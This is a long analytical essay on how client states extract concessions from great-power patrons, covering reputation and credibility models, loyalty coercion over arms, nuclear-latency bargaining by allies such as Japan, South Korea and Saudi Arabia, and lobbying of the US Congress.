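The best-known version of this idea is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book on military threats. He wrote that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe it would react in another. He imagined Washington letting the Soviets have California and then going to war over Texas, in which case the Soviets could fairly complain that nobody had warned them. To deter attacks on distant places, he argued, the United States had to make its commitment to them more like its commitment to California.

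Schelling worried that Europeans or Asians would think Americans were cowards, but he worried far more that Soviet leaders would. Client governments usually talk about the patron's other clients instead. A rival that doubts the patron may attack one of the patron's clients, while a client with the same doubts may become neutral, arm itself or change sides. Evidence about how rivals react is therefore a poor guide to how clients will react.

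A state can benefit from this fear without being an ally. India had no defence treaty with the United States when China attacked it in 1962, but American military help soon arrived. Schelling thought Washington acted mainly to restrain China and to reassure other governments. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had scorned treaties because he expected help without one. But the protected state has less say, because a patron that fights for its own reputation may do so even if the victim would prefer it not to.

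### Five clients and one threat

Suppose a patron has five clients, each worth 20 to it, and a rival threatens one of them. Defending that client would cost 50, so it is not worth saving for its own sake. But if the patron abandons it, each of the other four may leave, with probability *p*. The patron then expects to lose

20 + 80*p*

It should defend the client if this is more than 50, which is true when *p* is above 37.5 per cent. The threshold depends on how many clients the patron has and, to a lesser extent, on how much the threatened one is worth.

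| Number of clients | Threshold if the threatened client is worth 20 | Threshold if it is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never worth defending | Never worth defending |
| 3 | 75 per cent | Never worth defending |
| 5 | 37.5 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 10 | 16.7 per cent | 27.8 per cent |
| 40 | 3.8 per cent | 6.4 per cent |

The last row is roughly the position of the United States in 1971, when Keohane counted close ties with almost forty countries. A patron with that many clients would defend a worthless one if it thought that abandoning it would create a one-in-ten chance of each of the others leaving. The client gains more by raising the patron's estimate of that chance than by making itself useful, and its best argument is that the others will judge the patron's promises by how it treats this client.

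A client can use its patron's fear of losing other clients to get more aid. If a patron has five clients, each worth 20, and sees a 50 per cent chance that abandoning one would lose it the other four, it would pay up to 60 to keep that client, because abandoning it means losing 20 for certain and another 40 on average. But all five clients can make the same argument, and a patron that paid each of them 50 would spend 250 to keep clients worth 100 in total.

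### Calculation and temperament

The example takes *p* as given, but sensible observers may not conclude anything from one abandonment. The economist Reinhard Selten studied a similar problem in 1978, using a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if they share the market, and nothing if the chain starts a price war, in which case the rival also earns nothing. A few early price wars seem worthwhile if they frighten off later rivals.

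In the last town, though, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the chain will share there as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. If a rival power tested each of the five clients once, the patron would abandon the fifth, so defending the fourth would not deter the rival. No client would then have any leverage from the patron's reputation. Selten called his result a paradox because, he admitted, he would fight early himself if he had to play.

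David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in every later rival. If a rival would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from a shared market, it stays out as long as it thinks the chance of facing a real fighter is above one half raised to the power of the number of towns left. That threshold is about 3 per cent with five towns left and 50 per cent in the last town.

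Kreps and Wilson's model explains how a calculating patron could fear that abandoning one client would lose it all the others. It also implies that a client has the most leverage while many other clients remain untested.

Leaders also differ in how much they care about looking weak. In her 2018 book *Who Fights for Reputation*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo traced this to self-monitoring, the psychological term for adjusting one's behaviour to the impression it makes. She ran survey experiments in the United States and Israel, asked historians to rate American presidents on the trait, and studied three presidents through archives, finding that leaders high in self-monitoring were more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve.

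Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that presidents who are more concerned with the impression they make on others, a trait psychologists call self-monitoring, are more willing to fight for a reputation for resolve. She rates Jimmy Carter low on this trait. In early 1978, while Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia fight Somalia, he turned down a proposal by his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to send an aircraft carrier towards the Horn of Africa as a show of resolve. If Yarhi-Milo is right, a client's warning about the patron's reputation may work on one president and fail with the next, even when the patron's clients and interests stay the same.

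### Do observers really draw the lesson?

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) reviews a series of studies that found little evidence that backing down in one dispute hurts a state's credibility in others. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions. Daryl Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders in the 1930s, or American officials judging the Soviets during the Cold War, based their predictions on whether the other side had backed down before. Khrushchev, for example, let his Berlin deadlines pass, and American officials went on taking his threats seriously. Press concluded that governments judge an opponent's credibility by its power and its interests in the dispute.

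In 1996, Jonathan Mercer studied the crises over Morocco and Bosnia in the decade before the First World War and argued that people explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances. When a state backs down, its rival is pleased, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not expect another. Allies are displeased, so they may blame the state's character. If Mercer is right, defending one client does little to reassure the others, who will attribute it to circumstances, but abandoning one may still alarm them. His theory therefore weakens the case for fighting to impress allies more than it weakens the fear of losing them.

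Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think these critics looked for evidence too late. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the opponent's record to judge how much it cares, so they no longer need to mention that record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over a colonial question. A historian who read only documents from after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

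One study of 2,332 military disputes and incidents between 1816 and 2001 counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and assumed that the effect would fade over ten years. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade, after allowing for its power and the number of disputes it had been in. The increase was about 60 per cent when the country that had won the concession was left out, so onlookers drew a weaker lesson. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no clear difference. Yielding over territory made another territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over something else had no clear effect on such challenges.

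This is good evidence that backing down invites further challenges. But a state may yield because of some lasting weakness that the data do not capture, and the same weakness may attract the next challenge. The results are also hard to apply to a patron's fear of losing clients, because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted challenges by rivals, not departures by allies. Any two states seldom have a dispute in a given year, and a 60 per cent increase in that small risk would fall far short of the 37.5 per cent that a patron with five clients needs, though a patron with forty would need much less.

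In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states that keep their alliance promises attract more partners and get better terms from them. This research is more about forming new alliances than losing existing ones. A reply in the same magazine accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but denied that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another.

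Events after South Vietnam fell in 1975 suggest that the fear was exaggerated. Thailand asked American forces to leave, and most had gone by mid-1976. Thailand and the Philippines both recognised Beijing, but Washington had begun its own approach to China four years earlier. Neither country gave up its defence ties with the United States.

### What the other allies want

A patron may also be wrong about which choice its other allies would prefer. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Washington had to decide how far to support Chiang over Quemoy and Matsu. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, found that the other allies wanted the United States to be reliable rather than loyal in every situation. A reliable ally, in Henry's sense, neither abandons its partners nor drags them into a war. New Zealand, which had its own treaty with the United States, took the ceasefire proposal to the Security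 Council, and Australia wanted Chiang to give the islands up.

The result of the five-client example changes if some clients fear war. Suppose two of the other four would each have a 50 per cent chance of leaving if the patron abandoned the threatened client. The other two would not mind the abandonment, but each would have a 25 per cent chance of leaving if the patron went to war. The patron's expected loss is now 40 if it abandons the client and 60 if it defends it. If all four had feared abandonment as much as the first two, the expected loss would have been 60 for abandoning the client and 50 for defending it.

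*Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (Henry, 2022) uses declassified documents to extend the argument to six American alliances in Asia and the Pacific. Henry accepts that the alliances affected one another, but argues that allies who feared escalation would welcome and even praise American disloyalty to another ally. The patron can also make an example of one client to show the others what behaviour it will accept.

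Henry's argument weakens the position of a client that provokes its neighbours, because the other allies it says are watching may hope the patron refuses to help. The argument has less force against a client that is the victim of an unprovoked attack. Other allies can easily imagine themselves in its place, and defending it gives them less reason to fear a needless war.

### Loyalty as a way to get arms

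A client can use its patron's fear even if that fear is mistaken. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, calls this "loyalty coercion". The client complains that its patron is mistreating or abandoning it, and suggests that others will notice. This works only if the patron believes its commitments are connected and other states see the client's treatment as a sign of how they will be treated. In the 1960s Washington worried that West Germany would claim abandonment if American military aid fell, because other Europeans would then doubt American protection too. Israel tried to present itself as a similar ally, but the Europeans did not see its treatment as a sign of how they would be treated.

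Spindel's main example of a client succeeding is Taiwan in the 1970s, when Richard Nixon and his successors were moving towards relations with Beijing. Taiwan's leaders reminded Washington of their support in Vietnam and told the American embassy in 1972 that American conduct "could not be reconciled with the requirements of alliance and friendship". That December the United States let Taiwan build F-5E fighters, which it had been requesting for a year and a half. Kissinger said privately that the United States did not need Taiwan and that the problem was how a sudden reversal would look to other countries. In November 1975, seven months after the fall of Saigon, he advised President Ford that seeming to abandon "yet another ally" would be unacceptable.

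Kissinger's remarks are strong evidence that the fear affected policy, since he had no need to flatter Taiwan in private. They are weaker evidence that Taiwan's complaints created the fear, because he could see for himself how another abandonment would look after Vietnam. The fighters also have another possible explanation, since Taiwan had just given up some of its older F-5s for the arms that Nixon was rushing to Saigon. Spindel also attributes to Taiwan's vice premier an October 1975 warning that European visitors doubted American help against Moscow. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Vice Premier Teng who met Kissinger that month was Deng Xiaoping, from Beijing, who raised European doubts to argue against American détente with the Soviets.

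Taiwan's gains were also limited. American arms sales to it rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, but American prices rose by about a third over the same years. Taiwan's appeals may have delayed the break and helped to keep the weapons coming, but Carter still recognised Beijing from the start of 1979 and ended the defence treaty with Taiwan a year later.

Pakistan made a similar appeal and got less from it. In October 1955 its army chief, Ayub Khan, who later became president, told an American official that the Saudi king had warned him not to trust the Americans and that other governments in the region were watching. Washington worried about the effect on the Middle East, but the aircraft and tanks Pakistan received in 1958 were part of an earlier plan. Ayub later threatened to turn elsewhere for arms, criticised the American war in Vietnam and signed several agreements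 with China. After Pakistan and India went to war in 1965, the United States stopped arming Pakistan.

Spindel attributes Pakistan's failure to its disloyalty, since a client courting its patron's enemy can hardly complain of betrayal. But her two cases cannot rule out the simpler explanation that Washington cared more about good relations with India than about Pakistan. She also notes that Saudi Arabia has recently combined the two approaches by blaming American neglect for its talks with Russia about buying air defence missiles.

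Miller (2026) argues in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* that threats to buy arms elsewhere still influence Washington. He says American officials avoid attaching conditions to military aid because they fear Chinese, Russian or Iranian arms sales, although research suggests that conditional aid influences partners more.

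## What does a client gain by threatening to build nuclear weapons?

A client that builds nuclear weapons gains a partial substitute for its patron and also harms the patron, whereas a client that buys arms from a new supplier still depends on a supplier. In the first section's example, a client whose patron could manage without it received 30 out of 100. Suppose a bomb would raise the client's outside option from 0 to 20 and, by harming the patron, cut the patron's from 40 to 10. The client's share would then rise by 25 to 55, with 10 of the increase coming from having a substitute for the patron and 15 from the damage to the patron.

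A threat to build a bomb is easier to believe than a threat to collapse. Collapse would have ruined Diem, but a bomb might be useful to its owner even after the patron had refused the client's demands. However, a bomb takes years to build, which gives the patron time to act.

A client gains little by threatening to build nuclear weapons if its patron would tolerate them. *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) explains why American officials have nearly always opposed such weapons, even for friends. A nuclear-armed ally might start a conflict and draw the United States in, as Kennedy's officials feared West Germany would do in pursuit of reunification. The ally's arsenal would probably be small and vulnerable, so it would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. Other states might also follow its example. But some presidents have objected less than others. Eisenhower thought the prospect of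 a West German bomb helped to keep the Soviet Union in check, and Donald Trump suggested as a candidate in 2016 that Japan and South Korea might be better off with nuclear weapons.

### Why a half-finished programme is worth most

Nuclear latency means having the technology to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Volpe argued in a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, that a client's leverage does not grow steadily as it gets closer to a bomb. The client has to convince its patron that it will build the bomb if refused and that it will stop if its demands are met. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives the patron more reason to doubt that the client will stop.

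If a client's bomb would do the patron 100 units of harm, the patron should pay at most 100 times the amount by which paying lowers the probability of a bomb.

| Client's programme | Chance of a bomb if the patron refuses | Chance if the patron pays | Most the patron would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 |
| Able to make the explosive material | 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 |
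| Nearly finished | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | 15 |

The percentages are invented, but Volpe finds the same upside-down U in the historical cases. He places the peak around the point where a country becomes able to produce fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium used in a bomb. Before that point, the patron can often stop the programme by cutting off foreign technology. Well beyond it, the client has more to dismantle, and the scientists, officers and officials who run the programme will resist. When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in 2015, its supreme leader had to overcome hard-liners who thought their negotiators were giving up too much.

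North Korea shows how this leverage can peak and then decline. In 1994 it could offer to freeze its plutonium programme before it had made much plutonium, and Washington agreed to a deal. By the 2000s it had produced large quantities, and the regime found reversing course much less attractive.

North Korea, however, was an adversary of the United States and had no American protection to lose. A client does, so its patron can punish it by withdrawing that protection. It is also less clear how much nuclear capability an ally needs before it gains leverage. West Germany was still building its capacity to extract plutonium when it began to benefit from American concern, and South Korea won a concession in 2023 without being able to make fissile material on any scale. For a rich country with a large nuclear industry, the prospect of acquiring the capability may be enough.

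### What the clients asked for and received

| Client | What it wanted | What it received | Did the programme stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | A share in control of NATO nuclear forces | A permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group | Yes, it gave up the weapons option |
| Japan, 1960s | Firmer protection and the return of Okinawa | Both | It renounced weapons but kept its civil plutonium work |
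| Israel, 1960s | Tanks, aircraft and a security guarantee | Tanks and aircraft, without a guarantee | No |
| South Korea, 1970s | American troops and firmer commitments | No major new commitment | Yes, under pressure |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Probably a deterrent more than a bargain | No new commitment | Yes, but it resumed work and had to stop again |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Money and arms | $3.2 billion over six years, and F-16 fighters | No |

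Japan comes closest to a clear success. By 1965 American officials thought it unlikely to build a bomb soon, but they worried about what it might do later. Volpe describes how Japanese leaders encouraged that worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open. Japan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, only after Washington had met its demands. But the United States had another reason to return Okinawa, because keeping it against Japanese wishes would have endangered the American bases there.

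Israel's nuclear work may have helped it get American weapons, though it never openly offered to trade its programme for them. Washington learned of the secret reactor at Dimona in 1960, and some American officials came to argue that a well-armed Israel would have less need of a bomb. When the United States agreed to sell Israel tanks in 1965, Israel pledged in writing not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. In November 1968 the Pentagon official Paul Warnke tried to make the sale of 50 Phantom jets depend on Israel signing the NPT. Israel refused, and President Johnson let the sale go ahead. By then Israel had probably assembled its first devices. The American sales were also a response to Soviet arms for Egypt and Syria.

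Pakistan's nuclear programme seems to have earned it very little. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid because of a secret uranium enrichment plant. That June, according to a cable quoted in *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017), State Department officials thought Pakistan might want the programme partly as a "bargaining chip" and might stop short of a weapon for the right offer, but no deal followed. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American arms to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration resumed aid in 1981 on a far larger scale, even though enrichment continued, and told Congress that a more secure Pakistan would have less reason to build a bomb. Aid stopped again in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, when President George H. W. Bush would no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Volpe's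 theory would predict that Pakistan got less in 1990 because its programme was much more advanced than in 1981, but the war in Afghanistan better explains both why aid resumed and why it stopped.

### When the patron threatens to leave

A patron can also threaten to punish the client instead of paying or refusing. In the middle row of the earlier table, suppose the patron could cut the chance of a bomb from 60 to 20 per cent by threatening to withdraw its protection, but would lose 10 through damaged trust. It would then pay the client at most 10 instead of 40, because the threat achieves the same result as paying.

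In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and argues that security guarantees may not be enough to keep an ally from getting nuclear weapons, and that the patron may also have to threaten military abandonment. His account makes Bonn look less successful than Volpe's does. The two are compatible if West Germany gave up the weapons option largely because it could not risk losing American troops, and received the Planning Group seat as compensation. The seat gave Bonn a voice in NATO's nuclear plans but no control over the weapons.

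South Korea had even less to bargain with. President Park Chung Hee started a nuclear weapons programme after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops, and he planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. He cancelled the purchase in early 1976 under American pressure. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul persisted with nuclear weapons. Park did not get a lasting promise on troops in return. In 1977 Jimmy Carter set out to withdraw the remaining ground forces. He suspended the plan in 1979, mainly citing new intelligence on the size of North Korea's army.

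Taiwan promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium but secretly resumed work on extraction facilities in the 1980s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington made Taipei shut the programme down. This gives patrons good reason to doubt the promises that Volpe's bargain depends on.

Clients usually seek a bomb because they fear abandonment, but they need protection most while the bomb is unfinished and a neighbour has reason to attack first. The patron's threat to leave is therefore strongest just when the client has revealed how worried it is. The patron may also end up with more control than before, through inspections and rules on nuclear fuel. But the threat works only if the patron is willing to carry it out. Washington was already reducing its protection of South Korea and Taiwan, but it was not willing to lose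 Pakistan during the Afghan war.

### A small arsenal meant for the patron to notice

Once a client has a few weapons, it can use them to get help in a war. In his 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, the political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a "catalytic" posture. The client keeps its weapons secret or ambiguous. If a war goes badly, it prepares them in a way that its patron's intelligence agencies will detect. The patron, fearing nuclear war, then sends arms or presses the enemy to stop. The client does not have to promise to disarm, so it can use this strategy even if it has gone too far to make such a promise.

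Narang attributes this posture to Israel until the early 1990s, South Africa in the 1980s and Pakistan from the mid-1980s until its tests in 1998. South Africa planned to reveal its bombs privately to Western governments if it faced a serious threat, and to test one if they still did not help, but it never reached that point. In 1990, during a crisis with India over Kashmir, reports that Pakistan might be preparing nuclear weapons contributed to an American diplomatic mission, although participants disagree about whether Pakistan did so.

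The best-known case is the October 1973 war, when Israel is said to have readied nuclear missiles to force Nixon to send arms. *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) concluded that American intelligence probably did detect some activity involving Israel's missiles, but found no good evidence that it was meant as a message to Washington. The United States also had a strong reason to send arms without such a message, since the Soviet Union was resupplying Egypt and Syria. Narang himself found that the catalytic posture did little to deter conventional attacks. A client that adopts it relies on a patron that may misread the signal or decide not to intervene.

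### Seoul's statement of 2023

In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, said that his country might need its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew, though it would rely on American protection "for now". In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes as an exchange of assurances. South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons, and the United States strengthened its promises, notably by setting up a Nuclear Consultative Group where the two governments regularly discuss nuclear matters.

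Some people in Seoul thought this a consolation prize. It resembled what West Germany had received in the 1960s, a say in planning without control over weapons. Yoon's remark probably affected the timing and form of the American offer, but North Korea's many missile tests in 2022 had already given Biden a reason to reassure Seoul. The concession has at least outlasted both presidencies. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026), the group was due to hold its seventh meeting in Washington in December 2026.

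Yoon's threat had some weight because South Korea has an advanced nuclear industry, and polls have found that about 70 per cent of the public favours a bomb. But opponents quoted in APLN's *Drivers and Constraints of Nuclear Proliferation* expect that if South Korea built one, the United States, Japan, the European Union and China would all apply legal and economic pressure, badly damaging its high-tech industries. Volpe adds that South Korea's nuclear agreements with Washington have limited it to small-scale experiments in making fissile material, which kept its nuclear capability below the level where he expects the most leverage.

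### Bargaining for the technology itself

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has asked for things that would raise that level. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and opened the way to talks on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. South Korea's money and engineers explain these gains better than any threat does. Seoul had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and American officials also want South Korean companies to help build reactors (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

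Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned that mentioning a bomb could complicate these talks (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). A South Korean official told reporters, including Korea JoongAng Daily's, that Washington would not supply nuclear material unless Seoul satisfied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate (*IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*). In December the Korea Herald reported that the negotiations had stalled after a first round in June, and that Washington had withheld some intelligence about North Korean nuclear sites for months. Seoul hoped to restart the talks.

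Saudi Arabia has made its threat more openly, but with much less ability to carry it out. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 and 2023 that his country would get a bomb if Iran did. In 2023 he was also seeking a defence pact with Washington. Volpe thought the threat was not credible, because the kingdom had almost no nuclear programme and pursuing a bomb would risk its American supplies and a conflict with Iran. He attributed Saudi bargaining power to oil, arms purchases, possible ties with China and the American desire for Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel.

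On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton 2026) explains that the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights. It provides for a two-year joint study before any decision on enrichment. In return, the Saudis agreed to work with American industry and "qualified suppliers". The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* argues that Washington demanded virtually nothing in return, but this argument undervalues the commercial terms.

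Supporters say that China or Russia would otherwise take the business. That is plausible for reactors, but Menton notes that neither has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology. Washington therefore conceded more on enrichment than its rivals were likely to offer, though it has committed only to a study. Saudi Arabia's long refusal to renounce enrichment also explains the concession better than fear of a Saudi bomb does, since a patron that took the bomb threat seriously would hardly offer a path to the technology needed to carry it out.

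In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the agreement, which would take effect after 14 December unless both houses stopped it. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that Trump was also insisting that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel, a condition missing from the signed text. If the Saudis eventually enrich uranium, they will have the latency they lacked in 2023, and Volpe expects that Washington would have to make concessions again to keep them from going further. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in its own agreement with the United States, but can ask for new terms if Washington gives another country in the region a better deal.

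## How do clients gain influence inside the patron's own politics?

A client that has reached a deal with an American president may still need Congress to accept it, as Saudi Arabia did with its nuclear agreement in December 2026. Many clients therefore also try to win over the patron's legislators, voters and newspapers, so that refusing the client's requests would hurt the leader personally, whether or not it would hurt his country.

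In the first section's example, a client whose patron could manage without it received 30 out of 100. Suppose the patron's leader would also lose 20 in votes, donations and legislative cooperation if he broke with the client. If he treats that like any other loss, his outside option falls from 40 to 20 and the client's share rises to 40, though the client has become no more useful to the patron's country.

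### The routes

Legislators vote on aid, and those who support a client can hold up a president's other business. In 1948, Truman needed the votes of Chiang's supporters in Congress to pass aid to Europe. An opposition party can promise the client more and accuse the president of betraying a friend. The officers and officials who work with the client may also argue its case inside the government, as Keohane observed.

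Members of a diaspora can make politicians fear losing votes for refusing a client's requests if they will switch their votes over one issue that other voters ignore. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greek American groups helped persuade Congress to cut off arms to Turkey. President Ford objected, and Turkey suspended work at American intelligence sites on its soil, but Congress did not lift the embargo until 1978.

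Clients without a large diaspora can hire lobbyists, who know which legislators matter and give them arguments and draft wording. Think tanks and newspapers can make refusing a client's request look weak or disloyal. Shapiro (2024), in *America's Ally Problem*, argues that these efforts often succeed because American politicians and voters want their president to look like the leader of a united alliance. An ally can therefore win concessions by threatening a public quarrel at a NATO summit.

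### The China Lobby

After Chiang's defeat in 1949, a loose group of Americans pressed their government to support him and shun Beijing. This "China Lobby" included Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time* and *Life*, the textile importer Alfred Kohlberg, and Walter Judd, a congressman who had been a medical missionary in China. Senator William Knowland of California spoke in support of Chiang so often that critics called him the senator from Formosa, an old name for Taiwan.

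The China lobby failed at first. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would give no military aid to Chiang's forces on Taiwan. He reversed himself in June, two days after North Korea invaded the South, and the invasion explains the change much better than anything the lobby did that spring.

The China lobby, which backed the Nationalist government on Taiwan, had some success in making contact with Beijing dangerous for American politicians. From 1953 the Committee of One Million collected signatures against giving Beijing China's seat at the United Nations, and Congress repeatedly passed resolutions opposing the change. Kennedy reportedly meant to leave the question for a second term. But many voters would have been hostile to Beijing without any lobby, because Chinese troops had killed thousands of Americans in Korea. The threat of being called soft on Communism also worked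 better against Democrats. Nixon, a long-standing anti-Communist, suffered little political damage at home when he went to Beijing in 1972.

There is clearer evidence that Taiwan's friends in Congress had influence in 1979. After Carter recognised Beijing, he sent Congress a bill that dealt mainly with trade and other unofficial ties to Taiwan. Congress added a statement that the United States would treat any use of force against Taiwan as a matter of grave concern, and a promise to make defensive arms available. The Taiwan Relations Act passed by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate, more than the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

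### Thieu and the election of 1968

A client can also deal with the politician who may replace the patron's leader. On 31 October 1968, five days before the presidential election, Lyndon Johnson announced a halt to the bombing of North Vietnam and wider peace talks in Paris. The news helped his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, who was running against Nixon. On 2 November Thieu announced that South Vietnam would not attend the talks.

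Anna Chennault, a Republican fundraiser and the widow of an American general who had fought for Chiang, had been passing messages between Nixon's campaign and South Vietnam's ambassador, Bui Diem. On the day of Thieu's announcement, the FBI recorded her telling Bui Diem to "hold on, we are gonna win". Nixon always denied a role, but in 2017 the biographer John Farrell published notes in which Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman recorded an order to keep Chennault "working on" South Vietnam. Johnson privately called the contacts treason but did not expose them.

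Nixon won by less than one percentage point, so Thieu's refusal to join the talks may have decided the election, though nobody can show that it did. It is also unclear whether Chennault's messages decided what Thieu did. He had his own reasons to stay away, above all that the Viet Cong would have seats at the talks, and he could work out for himself that Nixon would probably suit him better.

Thieu gained only a few weeks. His delegation went to Paris in December 1968, and in June 1969 Nixon began to bring American troops home. An opposition candidate's promises are unreliable because he can drop them once he has won.

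### Koreagate

South Korea began a campaign to influence Congress after Nixon decided to withdraw some American troops from the country. Its intelligence service worked with Tongsun Park, a Washington businessman who earned commissions on American rice sold to South Korea. Park spent part of the money on gifts and campaign contributions for members of Congress. *The Washington Post* exposed the scheme in October 1976. Richard Hanna, a former congressman, went to prison, and the House reprimanded three sitting members.

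It is hard to say what the money bought, because some of the legislators closest to Tongsun Park came from rice-growing states and wanted the rice sales anyway. After the exposure, association with Seoul became a liability, and Congress was slow to approve $800 million of military equipment that Carter had promised South Korea to make up for his planned troop withdrawal. In April 1978 he postponed most of the first stage of the withdrawal because the equipment had not been approved. The scandal helped keep American soldiers in Korea, as Park Chung Hee had wanted, though nobody in Seoul had planned it that way.

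Bribery still happens. Senator Bob Menendez, who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had received gold bars and cash, was convicted in 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft. Lawful lobbying is more common. Qatar pays one firm $55,000 a month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections*. Two of the firm's partners each gave roughly $50,000 to political committees in 2025 and met some of the politicians who had received their donations.

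### The argument over Israel

In 2006 the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued in the *London Review of Books* that American support for Israel, then about $3 billion a year, went far beyond what Israel's strategic value or moral claims could justify. They attributed the excess to a loose coalition of pro-Israel groups, the best known of which is the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). They described the coalition as an ordinary interest group that was unusually effective, and argued that it was a critical cause, though not the only one, of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

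Mearsheimer and Walt's "The Israel Lobby" credits the lobby with American support for Israel after rejecting other explanations, so its case depends on whether those rejections are sound. One of the other explanations is that many Americans sympathise with Israel. The historian Walter Russell Mead pointed to a long tradition of support among American Christians, and legislators who follow their constituents' wishes would back Israel without pressure from a lobby.

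Another explanation for American support of Israel is that Israel was useful. Noam Chomsky, who disliked the alliance as much as Mearsheimer and Walt did, thought Washington backed Israel because it served American power. The timing of the aid partly supports his view. In September 1970 Israel mobilised at Washington's request to deter Syria from intervening further in Jordan, and American military loans to Israel rose from $30 million that year to $545 million the next, when AIPAC was still a small organisation. Mearsheimer and Walt can answer that generous aid continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had been the main reason for wanting Israel's help.

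Robert Lieberman, another political scientist, objected in 2009 that Mearsheimer and Walt had not shown that the pro-Israel lobby changed what Congress did. Pro-Israel donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so donations and votes would be correlated even if the money had no effect. The claim that the lobby helped cause the Iraq War is the most doubtful part of the argument, since President George W. Bush and his advisers had their own reasons for war.

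The pro-Israel lobby does not always work for the Israeli government, because its members are Americans with their own opinions. In 1992 Israel's new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, rebuked AIPAC's leaders for fighting the White House on his predecessor's behalf.

### When presidents got their way

Presidents have beaten Israel's supporters in Congress several times. In early 1957 the Senate leaders of both parties opposed sanctions on Israel, but Eisenhower kept up his pressure until Israel agreed to leave the Sinai.

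| President | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1975 | He withheld new arms deals to press Israel to pull back in the Sinai | 76 senators wrote to him in support of Israel. It pulled back in September in return for more aid |
| Reagan, 1981 | He sold radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia | The House voted against the sale, but the Senate allowed it by 52 votes to 48 |
| George H. W. Bush, 1991–92 | He delayed $10 billion in loan guarantees over Israeli settlements | Congress accepted the delay. He agreed to the guarantees after Rabin took office |
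| Obama, 2015 | He made a nuclear agreement with Iran | Opponents had 58 votes in the Senate, two short of what they needed |
| Biden, 2024 | He held back some weapons during the war in Gaza | A week later he moved ahead with a $1 billion arms package |

Congressional rules explain part of the pattern. Reagan's opponents needed both houses to block his sale, and Obama's needed 60 senators to bring their resolution to a vote, so each president could win without majority support in Congress. Bush's position was strong because Israel was asking for something new.

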